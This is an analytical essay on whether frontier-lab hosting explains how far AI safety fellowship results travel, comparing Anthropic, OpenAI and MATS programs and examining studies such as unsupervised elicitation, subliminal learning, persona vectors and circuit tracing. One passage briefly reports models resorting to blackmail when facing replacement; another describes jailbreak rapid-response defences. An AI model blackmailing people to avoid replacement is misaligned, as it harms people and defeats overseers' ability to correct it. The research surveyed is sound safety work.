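# Does hosting by a frontier AI laboratory explain the reach of safety fellowship results?

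## Lab-run and independent fellowships, and what reach means

An AI safety fellowship is a funded placement of a few months in which a newcomer works with a more experienced mentor on a project in AI safety, which is roughly research on keeping AI systems from doing serious harm. The fellow gets a stipend, money for computing and usually a desk near other fellows, and is expected to have something to publish by the end.

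The host is the organisation that runs the fellowship, selects the fellows and funds them. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are frontier laboratories, meaning companies that train the most capable models. Other hosts are independent, meaning they train no frontier models. MATS is the largest independent program covered here, and Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* is a notice for another.

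Several results from Anthropic's program became widely known, and people disagree about why. Some credit Anthropic's hosting, which they say helped through access to models, co-authors on its staff and publicity. Others argue that most of these results needed only small models that anyone can download, and would have become about as well known wherever the work was done.

### The programs in late 2026

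Anthropic announced its Fellows Program in December 2024 as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, who would spend six months on a safety project with a mentor from the company. Fellows would not be employees. They would work from shared workspaces, visit Anthropic's offices, and meet their mentors weekly. Each would aim to finish the program with a paper as first or joint first author.

The pilot grew quickly, and Anthropic now counts more than 200 fellows since early 2025. It has also shortened the term to four months. Mentors pitch project ideas, and fellows pick one and shape it with the mentor. The idea behind a fellow's paper will therefore often come from Anthropic staff. This makes it harder to credit the result to the fellow alone or to imagine the same paper coming out of a different program.

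The name "Anthropic Fellows" now also covers work outside safety. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists tracks for January 2027 in safety, security, machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Anthropic's separate fellowships in science and "conceptual reasoning" don't belong in a comparison of safety fellowships. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* describes them as fixed-term contracts based at the company's headquarters, paying $100,000 to $167,000 for four months of work on making Claude reason better.

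MATS is a nonprofit funded by philanthropy. Its first full-scale cohort, in summer 2022, had 31 fellows and 7 mentors. For summer 2026 it planned on 120 fellows and 100 mentors, some of whom work at frontier laboratories. The main phase lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Fellows can then apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, and in recent cohorts about 80% of those who applied got one. Some mentors offer fellows a menu of projects, some assign the direction, and others settle it in conversation with the fellow over the first couple of weeks.

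OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship for outside researchers in April 2026. Waters (2026), in *OpenAI Launches Fellowship to Fund External AI Safety Research*, gives its length as six months, though the dates (14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027) come to a little under five. Each fellow is expected to produce a paper, a benchmark, a dataset or something of similar size by the end. The first cohort has no results to judge yet, so for now any evidence about lab-run safety fellowships is about Anthropic's.

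OpenAI and Anthropic both use an outside organisation, Constellation, for their fellowships. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026) describes Constellation as a nonprofit that supports AI safety research, and OpenAI's fellows can work there in Berkeley. Constellation also runs the Berkeley workspace for Anthropic's fellows and manages Anthropic's applications and interviews. A fellow in a lab-run program may therefore spend very little time inside the lab.

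The programs differ more in money. The OpenAI figures come from Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026), and the autumn 2026 MATS figures come from *Apply by Jun. 7* (2026), a notice by Dhan, a MATS staff member.

| Program and cohort | Length | Stipend | Compute per fellow | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 pilot | 6 months | $2,100 a week | about $10,000 a month, including other research costs | Anthropic |
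| Anthropic, May and July 2026 | 4 months | $3,850 a week | about $15,000 a month | Anthropic |
| OpenAI, first cohort | just under 5 months | $3,850 a week | up to $15,000 a month | Exame |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | 10 weeks | $5,000 a month | $8,000 a month | Dhan |
| MATS, winter 2027 | starts 19 January | $19,200 in all | $24,000 in all | MATS |
| MATS extension | 6 months, renewable | $7,680 a month, including housing | $8,000 a month | MATS |

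(MATS fellows also get free housing and food in the main phase, so the stipends are further apart on paper than in practice.)

A fellow at either company has nearly twice as much compute funding per month as a MATS fellow, but a MATS fellow who gets an extension can receive more in total. Anthropic provides about $60,000 over four months. On the winter 2027 terms, MATS provides $24,000 for the main phase and another $48,000 for a six-month extension, for a total of $72,000 over about nine months. A MATS fellow who stops after the main phase has well under half of Anthropic's total. If compute funding explains any difference in reach, it is probably because company fellows can finish sooner or because some MATS fellows never get an extension. The difference in funding seems unlikely to put a whole class of experiments out of a MATS fellow's range.

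Other developers offer less to compare. Google DeepMind does not appear to run a safety fellowship, but it supplies mentors to MATS. MATS's *Google DeepMind* describes a group of projects on detecting and limiting the risk from scheming AI, meaning systems that pursue hidden aims. The company also joined a funding call of up to $10 million for outside researchers, described in Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), which offers grants but no placements. Yeh (2026), in *Meet the 2026 Google PhD Fellows*, reports $13 million for 148 people, but this is general doctoral funding. It is unclear whether Meta or any other developer runs something comparable.

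### What a fellow can get access to

"Model access" can mean very different things, and a lot of the disagreement depends on which of them a project needed.

Open-weight models give researchers the most access. Anyone can download the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. A researcher can then record what happens inside the model as it processes a sentence, switch parts of it off, retrain it on new data, and pass the whole set-up to a sceptic who wants to check the work. The constraint is hardware, which the compute budget covers.

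Public API access is paid use of a closed model over the internet. An API (application programming interface) is the channel through which one program calls another. The researcher sends text and gets text back. Sometimes the company also offers fine-tuning, where it trains a private copy of the model on examples the researcher uploads. But the parameters stay hidden, so nobody outside the company can look at the model's internals directly. If the company retires the model, outsiders can no longer rerun the experiment.

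Internal access covers everything that only the developer can provide: unreleased models, the parameters of closed models, training systems, and user data. A charity can fund the first two levels of access but not this one.

Some of the fellows' projects that Anthropic advertises show how the requirement changes with the question. One concerns subliminal learning, in which a model passes on a trait through data that has nothing to do with the trait. A "teacher" model that loves owls writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers comes to prefer owls as well. To test this somebody has to be able to train the student, so plain text-in, text-out use won't do, but an open-weight model or a fine-tuning API will. Another project traces the steps a model takes internally on the way to an answer, and for that the researcher needs the parameters. A third placed 16 frontier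 models in simulated companies where they could send emails, and found models from several developers resorting to blackmail when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. An experimenter can do that by sending text. (And since the models came from competing companies, internal access at any one of them would have covered only some of the 16.)

This doesn't establish which kind of model each project used. A team inside a laboratory might well use a closed model for work it could have done with an open one.

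The written rules are a partial guide. Anthropic announced in December 2024 that all projects would use "publicly available APIs and open-source models". It used looser wording in the job description for the May and July 2026 cohorts, writing that fellows would "primarily use external infrastructure", such as open-source models and public APIs. The same wording appears in the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, an undated listing for its graduate students.

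The change from "all" to "primarily" leaves room for exceptions, but their number and kind are unstated. It may mean that a few later projects used internal models, or only that whoever drafted the job advertisement was being cautious and wanted to allow for the occasional internal tool. The wording fits both readings, so it is weak evidence for either. The stricter rule is also limited as evidence, because Anthropic wrote it as a plan before the first cohort started. Only the papers themselves can show whether everyone followed it.

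OpenAI says more bluntly that its fellows will get API credits but "will not have internal system access". If the company keeps to that, its first cohort will be a useful test case, because private use of the models could not explain any unusual reach of the fellows' results. MATS has no frontier models of its own, so a MATS fellow who gets more than public access must get it through a mentor's employer.

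All of these rules restrict what fellows use, but none covers what mentors know. A mentor who has seen an unreleased model do something strange in training can pitch a project on that behaviour, and the fellow can study it in a small open-weight model without breaking any rule. Anyone could run that experiment, though people without the mentor's knowledge might not have thought of it. Someone who credits the host and someone who credits open models could both cite the resulting paper as support.

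### Four ways for a result to travel

Reach is how far a result travels. The term can mean at least four things, so reach isn't a single quantity.

Citations are the easiest measure of reach to count, but they build up slowly and favour academic papers over blog posts. A citation can also mean very little, as when a paper is one of ten listed as background. Follow-up research that extends a result, repeats it or tries to refute it is the more demanding measure. Counting it means reading the later papers and judging how far they depend on the first one.

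Developers use a finding when they build it into how they train, test or protect their models. This may be the most important measure of reach for safety, and it is the hardest to see from outside. For example, one Anthropic fellow worked on a way to respond rapidly to new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) by blocking a whole class of them after seeing a handful. Anthropic calls this work a key component of its ASL-3 safeguards, the protections it applies under the third of its AI Safety Levels. If that description is right, the work has real reach, but Anthropic is both the host and the user here, and outsiders mostly have to take its word for how much the method contributes.

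Reach can also mean press and public attention, which can arrive within hours and does not require any researcher to use the work. Exame's story about OpenAI's fellowship mentioned a project from Anthropic's rival program, in which fellows built agents that found $4.6 million worth of vulnerabilities in blockchain contracts. The magazine took the description from a company statement. Such coverage counts as reach among a business magazine's readers, but it would not add to a citation count.

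A project can rank high on one of these measures and low on another, as two projects on MATS's page for the summer 2022 cohort show. The first is SolidGoldMagikarp, by Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins. Language models read text in chunks called tokens, and Rumbelow and Watkins found that certain odd tokens, including "SolidGoldMagikarp", made GPT models respond in baffling ways, such as by insulting Watkins. People in the field talked about the project a great deal, but MATS lists it with 18 citations.

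The second is a study by Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda of universality, the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar internal mechanisms. They trained small networks on group composition. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that can be chained together, like the rotations and reflections of a square. The networks were given two operations and had to name the single one that has the same effect as doing both. The researchers proposed an algorithm the networks might be using, based on representation theory, in which each operation becomes a matrix and chaining operations becomes multiplying matrices. They then looked for that algorithm in the networks' weights and outputs, and checked their interpretation by ablation, which means removing parts of a network and seeing what stopped working.

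The networks in the paper consistently learned mechanisms from the same family, but which of those mechanisms a given network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. A newspaper seems unlikely to cover that result, but MATS lists the paper with 144 citations, eight times as many as SolidGoldMagikarp.

The "much discussed" half of this contrast rests on general reputation, since there is no count of discussions to compare with the citation counts. The difference in format could also account for much of the citation gap, because SolidGoldMagikarp was published as a forum post, and academics cite forum posts less. Still, both projects came through the same independent host, so the kind of host can't explain why one has eight times the citations of the other. Anyone who claims that a laboratory's backing gives results more reach has to specify how reach is measured, because a company blog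 with a large readership could plausibly bring a lot of press attention in the first week and add almost nothing to citations three years later.

### The causal question

Suppose lab-run fellowships do turn out to have the further-travelling results, on some stated measure. That alone would not show that the laboratories made the results travel. The observed gap is a sum of two parts:

*gap in average reach = what the laboratory added to its own projects + the head start those projects would have had anyway*

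The second term is the selection effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that lab-run papers average 100 citations and independent ones 40. If the lab-run papers would have averaged 90 under an independent host, then the laboratory is responsible for 10 of the 60 extra citations, and the other 50 come from who got in and which projects they chose. Nobody observes the 90, because each project happens once, under one host. Researchers have to estimate what would have happened elsewhere (the counterfactual) from some comparison.

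Selection effects could be large. Anthropic puts applicants through technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion, and looks for people who would be interested in a full-time job at the company. MATS tests applicants to its empirical track on research taste and coding. Mentors then rank the applicants they want, and MATS makes offers by matching those rankings against the applicants' own. If the strongest candidates get into both programs and tend to prefer one, that program's papers will look better even if the program doesn't help its fellows. Projects are selected too, since Anthropic's fellows work on questions that fit the company's research priorities, and those may be questions other people were about to find interesting anyway.

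For any given result, the question is whether the same fellow, with the same project, would have had less reach under another host. Answering it also requires specifying what would change with the host, which supplies the stipend, compute, mentor, access and announcement. Moving a project from Anthropic to MATS might change all of these, or it might leave the fellow with the same Anthropic mentor and the same open-weight model and change only the name on the program. A person could believe that the first move would greatly reduce a project's reach while the second would hardly reduce it.

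## The case that the host laboratory explains the reach

A laboratory could plausibly extend the reach of its fellows' results by giving them models and systems that outsiders lack, directing them to questions that matter to a developer, putting its own researchers on the papers, and publicising the results. Someone can accept one of these explanations without the others, so it helps to consider them separately. The combined argument has to be pieced together from different sources, because Anthropic's contributions to it are mostly recruiting material and the academic literature on model access is mainly about audits, which are outside checks on a company's system.

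### Four links from host to reach

A host lab could extend the reach of fellows' results by giving them access to its private systems. Some findings appear only in those systems, or convince people only when they come from there, so outsiders can't produce them. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that people who can see inside a system can examine it far more thoroughly than people who can only send it questions. If access explains reach, the papers from lab-hosted fellowships with the widest reach should be the ones with experiments on private models or data. Outsiders who try the same experiments on open-weight models should get weaker results, or none.

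A developer also knows which problems are hindering its work. Anthropic tells applicants that they will investigate some of its "highest priority AI safety research questions". When it launched the program, Anthropic said that earlier collaborations with outsiders had sped up work on its own safety priorities. It counted about a dozen such projects in the preceding year, many of them published at top venues. A project chosen to serve a developer's priorities has a likely user from the start. This choice should therefore mainly increase developers' use of the results, and it should help a fellow who works entirely on small open-weight models as much as one with internal access. It should also help MATS fellows whenever someone from a laboratory proposes the project.

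Lab-staff co-authors could both improve a paper and attract readers to it. Jan Leike, an Anthropic researcher on the program's list of potential mentors, recommends the program to applicants as a chance to collaborate "with leading researchers". His comment is about supervision, and the effect on readership is an inference from how academic reputation usually works. If that inference is right, papers with prominent staff co-authors should receive more citations and lead to more follow-up research, and the same co-author should help a MATS paper about as much.

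Publicity is the easiest link to observe. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* presents "a new Anthropic Fellows study" on the company's main website, where people who came for company news will come across it. This shows that fellows can reach a large audience through the company's website, but not how much the website adds to a paper's reach. The effect should be largest in the first days and in the press, and smallest for developer use, since an engineer deciding whether to deploy a safeguard can test it. The same paper should also get less attention if a host with fewer readers announces it.

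A paper with a private model, a famous co-author and a company blog post fits all of these predictions, so we can learn little from it about which link increased its reach. Two cases are more useful because in each the laboratory seems to have supplied something identifiable.

### Unsupervised elicitation

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to train a model without human labels. Developers normally take a pretrained model, which has learned to continue text from a very large body of writing, and train it further on people's judgments of which answers are good. That stops working when the task is too hard for people to judge. Wen and colleagues instead had the pretrained model label the examples, then fine-tuned it on those labels.

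The difficulty is in choosing labels that are any good. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labelled examples *D* with a high score:

*U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)*

To compute mutual predictability, *P(D)*, the algorithm hides one label, shows the model all the other labelled examples, and takes the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the hidden label. It repeats this for every example and adds the results. The total is high when the labels look as though they all follow from one concept the model already has. For example, marking "honesty is more harmless than lying" as true makes it more likely that "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" is also true.

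A trivial solution would be to give every example the same label, which makes each label easy to predict. *I(D)* guards against this by counting contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked correct. The constant *α* sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions.

Nobody can try every possible labelling of a couple of thousand examples, so ICM searches step by step. It starts with a few random labels (eight often worked well), then labels or relabels one example at a time and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and, to avoid getting stuck, sometimes keeps one that lowers it, though less often as the search goes on.

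Most of the experiments used Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters for the mathematics task and 70 billion for the misconceptions and reply tasks. Accuracy after fine-tuning, in per cent, was as follows.

| Task | Reference labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging solutions to maths problems | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Spotting common misconceptions | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
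| Picking the more helpful and harmless reply | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Guessing which blog post a man wrote | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

(The reference labels are the benchmark's correct answers, except in the third row, where they are single judgments from crowd workers.)

The researchers included the last task because models are much better at it than people, and their human annotators scored only 60%. But ICM did no better than guessing when the team secretly preferred poems that mentioned the sun, because the model had no reason to connect the sun with good poetry.

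An independent fellow could probably have done all of that. The models are downloadable, the training sets had fewer than 3,000 examples each, and ICM needed about two to four iterations per label.

For the experiments on Claude, by contrast, Wen and colleagues used nearly 400,000 examples from the data behind the released Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the first version of the paper, from June 2025, they discarded the human labels, used ICM to label 6,000 examples, and trained a model on those to label the rest. They then used the new labels to train a reward model, which scores answers so that reinforcement learning can push an assistant towards the high-scoring ones. It reached 75.0% accuracy on a standard test, against 72.2% for a reward model trained on the human labels. An assistant trained with it won 60% of comparisons against one trained with the human-label reward model. Wen and colleagues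 judged those comparisons using the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The revised version replaced this with a larger experiment on Claude 4 Sonnet, and the claim became weaker. The new assistant only matched its human-supervised counterpart on average, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. When Wen and colleagues gave both methods the same 5,000 comparisons, ICM's reward model was less accurate on average than the one trained on human labels. It did outperform, by 6%, a reward model trained on just 512 human labels.

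For these experiments, the team needed Claude models that had not yet been trained as assistants, Anthropic's preference data, and its production reward models. An outsider, who had none of these, could have published the algorithm and every row of the table, but not the claim that the method works when training a commercial assistant. That claim was prominent in the announcement. The forum post *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* includes a Twitter thread that opens with "New Anthropic research" and turns to the Claude assistant in the next sentence. The thread doesn't mention a fellowship. It is unknown how many readers came because of the Claude result and would have skipped a paper about Llama.

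It is also hard to tell how far this was a fellowship project. Wen and colleagues list most of the authors as "Anthropic" and identify nobody as a fellow. They don't report who ran the Claude experiments, except that one unnamed co-author repeated the findings on Claude 3.5 Haiku with separate code. One co-author, Jacob Goldman-Wetzler, appears under the Anthropic Fellows Program in a paper that Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) published the following month. So the "Anthropic" label in the elicitation paper very likely covers at least one fellow, and it can't be used to separate fellows from staff. Wen had been a MATS fellow in summer 2024, and MATS's *Jiaxin Wen* lists Ethan Perez, a co-author of the elicitation paper at Anthropic, among his mentors. It is unconfirmed whether Wen was later an Anthropic fellow.

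The paper has had follow-up research, some of it by people connected to the host laboratory. In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods of this kind under more realistic conditions and found none that worked reliably. Canavan and Shrivastava list both MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program as affiliations, and their co-author Fabien Roger, of Anthropic, is also an author of the revised elicitation paper. A laboratory with a large fellowship can produce some of its own follow-up research. This counts as reach, but it is weaker evidence of wide interest than the same work by unconnected researchers.

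### Rapid response to jailbreaks

The work on rapid response to new jailbreaks is the clearest example of a developer using a fellow's result. Anthropic describes it as a key component of its ASL-3 safeguards.

Other company documents support part of this, since they show that Anthropic uses rapid response. Its May 2025 report on ASL-3 gives rapid response its own heading among the deployment measures, alongside real-time classifiers, offline monitoring and a bug bounty. Another account of its safeguards refers to "a range of rapid response options with different tradeoffs". But that range could include several methods besides the fellow's, and the word "key" comes from a page meant to attract applicants.

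The fellow may not have been in Anthropic's program. The company's description closely matches the description of the method in *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024). That paper came out in November 2024, a month before Anthropic announced its fellowship and about four months before the first fellows were due to start. The first author, Alwin Peng, lists Anthropic as his affiliation and notes that the work started during MATS. If this is the work Anthropic means, its best example of developer use began in an independent fellowship.

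The case still supports the laboratory as an explanation, though it supports hosting less clearly. Peng and colleagues set out to protect OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, so the main experiments did not depend on private access to Claude. Anthropic contributed a product that people were trying to misuse, and co-authors on its staff who were in a position to get the method adopted. An outsider with the same idea could have published it, and any developer could have adopted it because the benchmark is open source, but it would probably have taken longer to reach a deployed system.

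### Why researchers ask for more than an API

Published arguments for deeper access cover more than fellowships. Casper and colleagues sort access into levels. An ordinary API gives black-box access, and an open-weight model gives white-box access. Grey-box access lies between them and adds some internal information to the outputs, such as the probabilities the model used to choose each word. They also describe "outside-the-box" access, which is information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including its training data and internal test results.

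Their main complaint about black-box testing is that there are too many possible inputs to try. Testers have to guess which ones matter, so they miss unusual failures. Testers also can't study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, the output alone may not show whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it.

Open-weight models solve much of this, but they often come without information beyond the weights, such as what was in the pretraining data. A sceptic of the elicitation paper, for example, could suspect that the benchmark answers were in Llama's pretraining data. Wen and colleagues had no access to that data, so they had to argue indirectly, such as by citing Llama's near-random accuracy on the mathematics task before any fine-tuning. For Claude 4 Sonnet, they could state that the production data they used was not in the pretraining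 data.

Other papers call for similar access. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) lists fine-tuning, model internals, older versions of models and "base" models, which are pretrained models that the company has not yet turned into assistants. The Claude half of the elicitation paper depended on base models, and a company could offer them through an API without giving away the parameters. Bucknall and Trager (2023) studied structured access, in which a developer gives researchers controlled use of a model without releasing it. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites them as showing that current APIs lack the depth and flexibility that many kinds of research require. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) recommends structured access for academics so that they can study industry's models independently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models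 For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) adds that evaluators need information about a model and enough time with it, and ties both to the European Union's Code of Practice, under which signatories must give evaluators adequate resources.

Black-box access also has advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats it as the minimum for an informative audit and points out that the results of such access accurately reflect how the system would behave in practice. It is also less risky than handing over the model.

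The larger problem with applying this literature to fellowships is that auditors can't choose which model to study. Studying Llama won't tell them whether a particular version of Claude is safe. But a researcher who wants to know whether language models in general can do something can pick an open one. The case for deeper access therefore supports the host explanation mainly when a fellow's claim is about a specific closed model or about how companies train their products.

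### The rules against internal access

The programs' own rules count against the idea that access to a laboratory's private systems explains the reach of fellows' results. Anthropic's fellows mainly use public APIs and open models, and OpenAI's fellows get no internal access.

One reply is that mentors can run the internal part themselves. A fellow could develop a method on Llama, a staff member could test it on Claude, and both experiments could go into the same paper without anyone breaking a rule. The elicitation paper combines both kinds of experiment, and it appeared during the pilot, when the announced rule was the stricter one. But it doesn't record who ran which experiment, so it shows only that a paper with a likely fellow on it can include internal work, not that a mentor ran that work. How often such papers appear is also unknown.

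The reply is also fairly easy to check against other papers. An experiment on a private model can persuade readers only if the paper reports it. If a fellowship paper reports only open models and public APIs, experiments that mentors ran internally can explain very little of its reach. Mentors might have used unreported trial runs to help the fellow decide which idea to pursue, but then the benefit came from choosing a better project.

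The objection is weaker against project choice, since the rules don't limit what mentors may suggest. But project choice could explain almost any successful project, because one can nearly always find a reason afterward why a developer would have cared about the result. It is a weak explanation unless it predicts that projects proposed by laboratory staff will outperform similar projects proposed by other mentors, on a measure fixed in advance.

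Both replies support the view that laboratories matter fairly well, but they give much weaker support to the view that it matters who runs the fellowship. An Anthropic researcher who mentors through MATS can propose the same question and could in principle run the same experiment on Claude, if the company allows it. The work on rapid response probably came about in roughly this way. Supporting the second view would require evidence that a company shares its systems or its best problems more readily with its own fellows than with MATS fellows who have the same mentors. That could easily be true, but neither the elicitation paper nor the rapid-response work shows it.

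## The case that small open models were enough

The elicitation paper needed Claude for its most prominent claim, but fellows in Anthropic's program and their co-authors produced three of the program's best-known results with models that anyone could download or rent. These results were subliminal learning, persona vectors, and a set of open-source tools for circuit tracing. If a laboratory's private systems played no part in producing a result, access to those systems can't explain why it spread.

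All three papers came out between May and July 2025, during the pilot. The models in them fit Anthropic's rule for the pilot, which allowed only public APIs and open-source models.

People who hold this view can grant that the mentors were good and the publicity was useful. They claim the same fellow with the same idea could have done the work at MATS, or in a university department with a few GPUs (the chips that train and run these models). They think the result would still have spread, because other researchers could try it themselves at little expense.

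### Subliminal learning

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) reported that a teacher model can pass a trait to a student model through data unrelated to that trait. In the standard experiment, the two are copies of the same model. The experimenter instructs the teacher to love cats, asks it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and filters out every answer that contains anything other than numbers. The experimenter then fine-tunes the student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats, and asks for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings. The student picks cats much more often than it did before training.

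The student picks up the trait mainly when it and the teacher start out as the same model, which suggests that the lists contain patterns specific to the model that wrote them. This matters for safety because developers often train new models on text that older models wrote, and filter it to keep bad behaviour out. Here the student picks up the trait even though the filter works as intended.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they trained through OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't publish the sizes of these models. The effect was less consistent in Qwen2.5-7B, Alibaba's open-weight model with about 7 billion parameters. They also produced a version of it in small, simple neural networks. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the Qwen experiment at the University of Chicago in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The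 model named cats in 9.5% of its answers before training and in 39.0% after training on numbers from a teacher model that favored cats.

The claim that small open models were enough slightly overstates the case for this paper, because its most consistent evidence came from closed models. Those models belonged to OpenAI, so Anthropic had no private access to offer its fellows. Public access was enough, and a MATS fellow could have opened the same kind of account and uploaded the same numbers.

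### Steering vectors, at MATS and then at Anthropic

Persona vectors build on a technique that a MATS project had already applied to open models. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which hold its intermediate results. A steering vector is a direction in the space of such lists. To find one, researchers run the model on texts that show some trait and on matched texts that don't, and subtract:

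*v = average activations with the trait − average activations without it*

Adding a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model generates text should strengthen the trait, and subtracting it should weaken the trait, both without retraining.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, did this at MATS with the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Meta's Llama 2. They used multiple-choice questions in which one answer showed a behaviour, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the other showed its opposite. Most of the questions came from Anthropic's existing evaluation datasets, and the team generated the rest with GPT-4. Averaging the differences over many questions cancels out what is particular to each question and leaves what is related to the behaviour. The team could use the resulting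 vectors to push Llama 2 towards or away from a behaviour.

In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) applied the technique to character traits as part of Anthropic's program, using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A language model turns a short description of a trait, such as sycophancy or malice, into contrasting instructions, and subtracting the activations they produce gives the vector. The researchers used these vectors to detect shifts in a model's character, to reverse them, and to predict which training data would cause them.

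All the models studied were open. An outsider would have had to use open models, because the method requires activations and commercial APIs return only text. Anthropic's staff can read Claude's activations, so the company could have offered a version of the project that used Claude, but the published result did not require it.

The two papers share a technique and use models of similar size, and the one from MATS, the independent program, came out 19 months earlier. Private access therefore can't have been a precondition for this kind of work, although the MATS team was not made up entirely of outsiders, since Evan Hubinger of Anthropic was a co-author. The papers are less useful as evidence about reach. A fair comparison would need citation counts taken at the same age, and the later paper could benefit from an audience that the earlier one had helped to create.

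Arditi is also the first author of *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, a 2024 MATS paper on how 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters decline harmful requests. Its supervisor, Neel Nanda, called it his most cited MATS paper, with over 400 citations at the time he wrote. The paper shows that an independent program can produce widely cited research using downloadable models, though a supervisor's most cited paper is an exception and isn't evidence of how widely a typical MATS result spreads.

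### Circuit tracing

The third Anthropic result is software. Anthropic's interpretability researchers had developed a way to draw attribution graphs, which partly reveal the steps a model takes between a prompt and its next word. For example, a model asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas might go through an internal step for Texas before answering Austin, and a graph can show that step.

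Two fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, built a library that draws these graphs for open-weight models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced the library and described first uses on Google's Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Meta's Llama 3.2 (1 billion). These are the smallest language models in any of the projects here.

Individual units inside a model rarely stand for one recognisable thing, so the library replaces part of each layer with a transcoder, a substitute trained to produce nearly the same output using "features" that are easier to interpret. Because the substitute isn't perfect, the library adds a correction for each prompt. It also freezes some of the model's other calculations, such as the attention weights between each word and the earlier ones, at the values they took on that prompt. The remaining calculations are linear, so their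 effects add up.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for the contribution of one feature, *s*, to a later one, *t*:

*contribution = a × w*

Here *a* is how active feature *s* is, and *w* is how much each unit of that activity changes the input to *t*. In an invented example, a "Texas" feature with an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.5 on "say Austin" adds 1.5 to that feature's input. A full graph contains too many such links to read, so researchers prune it. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026), which follows the fellows' method, keeps the 4,096 most influential features, then looks for the smallest graph that preserves 80% of the nodes' influence and 95% of the links' influence.

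The website Neuronpedia hosts a version that runs in a browser. Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, reported that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs by 13 June, 15 days after the release. One user can make dozens of graphs, so the number of users is unknown, and some were presumably just having a look. Even so, the public could not have done this with Claude, because drawing a graph requires the model's parameters, which Anthropic doesn't release.

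Anthropic's own researchers first demonstrated attribution graphs on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed model, before the fellows' release. The fellows made the method usable on open models, which people outside the company could use.

### What a run costs

A rough rule gives the computing needed to train a model:

*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

Fine-tuning takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to process the text, and the other four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 5 million tokens therefore takes about 6 × 7×10⁹ × 5×10⁶ = 2.1×10¹⁷ operations. One GPU that sustains 4×10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in about nine minutes.

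Settings from a real experiment give a similar estimate. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) trained each student model for four passes over 10,000 number lists of at most 100 tokens each. That is at most 4 million tokens, which would take seven minutes of training for a 7-billion-parameter model. The model also has to process the prompts, which would double the time to 14 minutes if they were as long as the lists.

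Most researchers in this area also use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. If *W₀* is one of the model's tables of parameters, LoRA replaces it with

*W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A*

where *B* and *A* are two thin tables, *r* (the rank) is how thin they are, and *α* sets the strength of the change. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers in place of 16 million. The saving is mostly in memory, since the text still has to pass through the whole model, but LoRA also cuts the operations by up to about a third.

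However, the formula leaves out the time needed to generate the teacher's numbers and question the student afterwards. It also leaves out unused GPU capacity, since small jobs rarely keep a GPU fully busy. Nief and colleagues found that a complete experiment took just under an hour on one GPU. They ran about 10,000 of these and put the total at about 12,000 GPU-hours, including failures and exploratory work.

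The table below converts this into money at an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour. The middle row covers the main comparison by Morgulis and Hewitt, who tested 17 preferences and phrases on four models, with four random seeds and two kinds of teacher. That comes to 544 training runs, excluding controls. The cost in that row is a rough figure because it assumes an hour for each run.

| Work | GPU-hours | Cost | Share of one month's compute at MATS ($8,000) | Share of one month's compute at Anthropic ($15,000) |
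|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subliminal-learning experiment | 1 | $3 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Main comparison by Morgulis and Hewitt | about 544 | about $1,600 | 20% | 11% |
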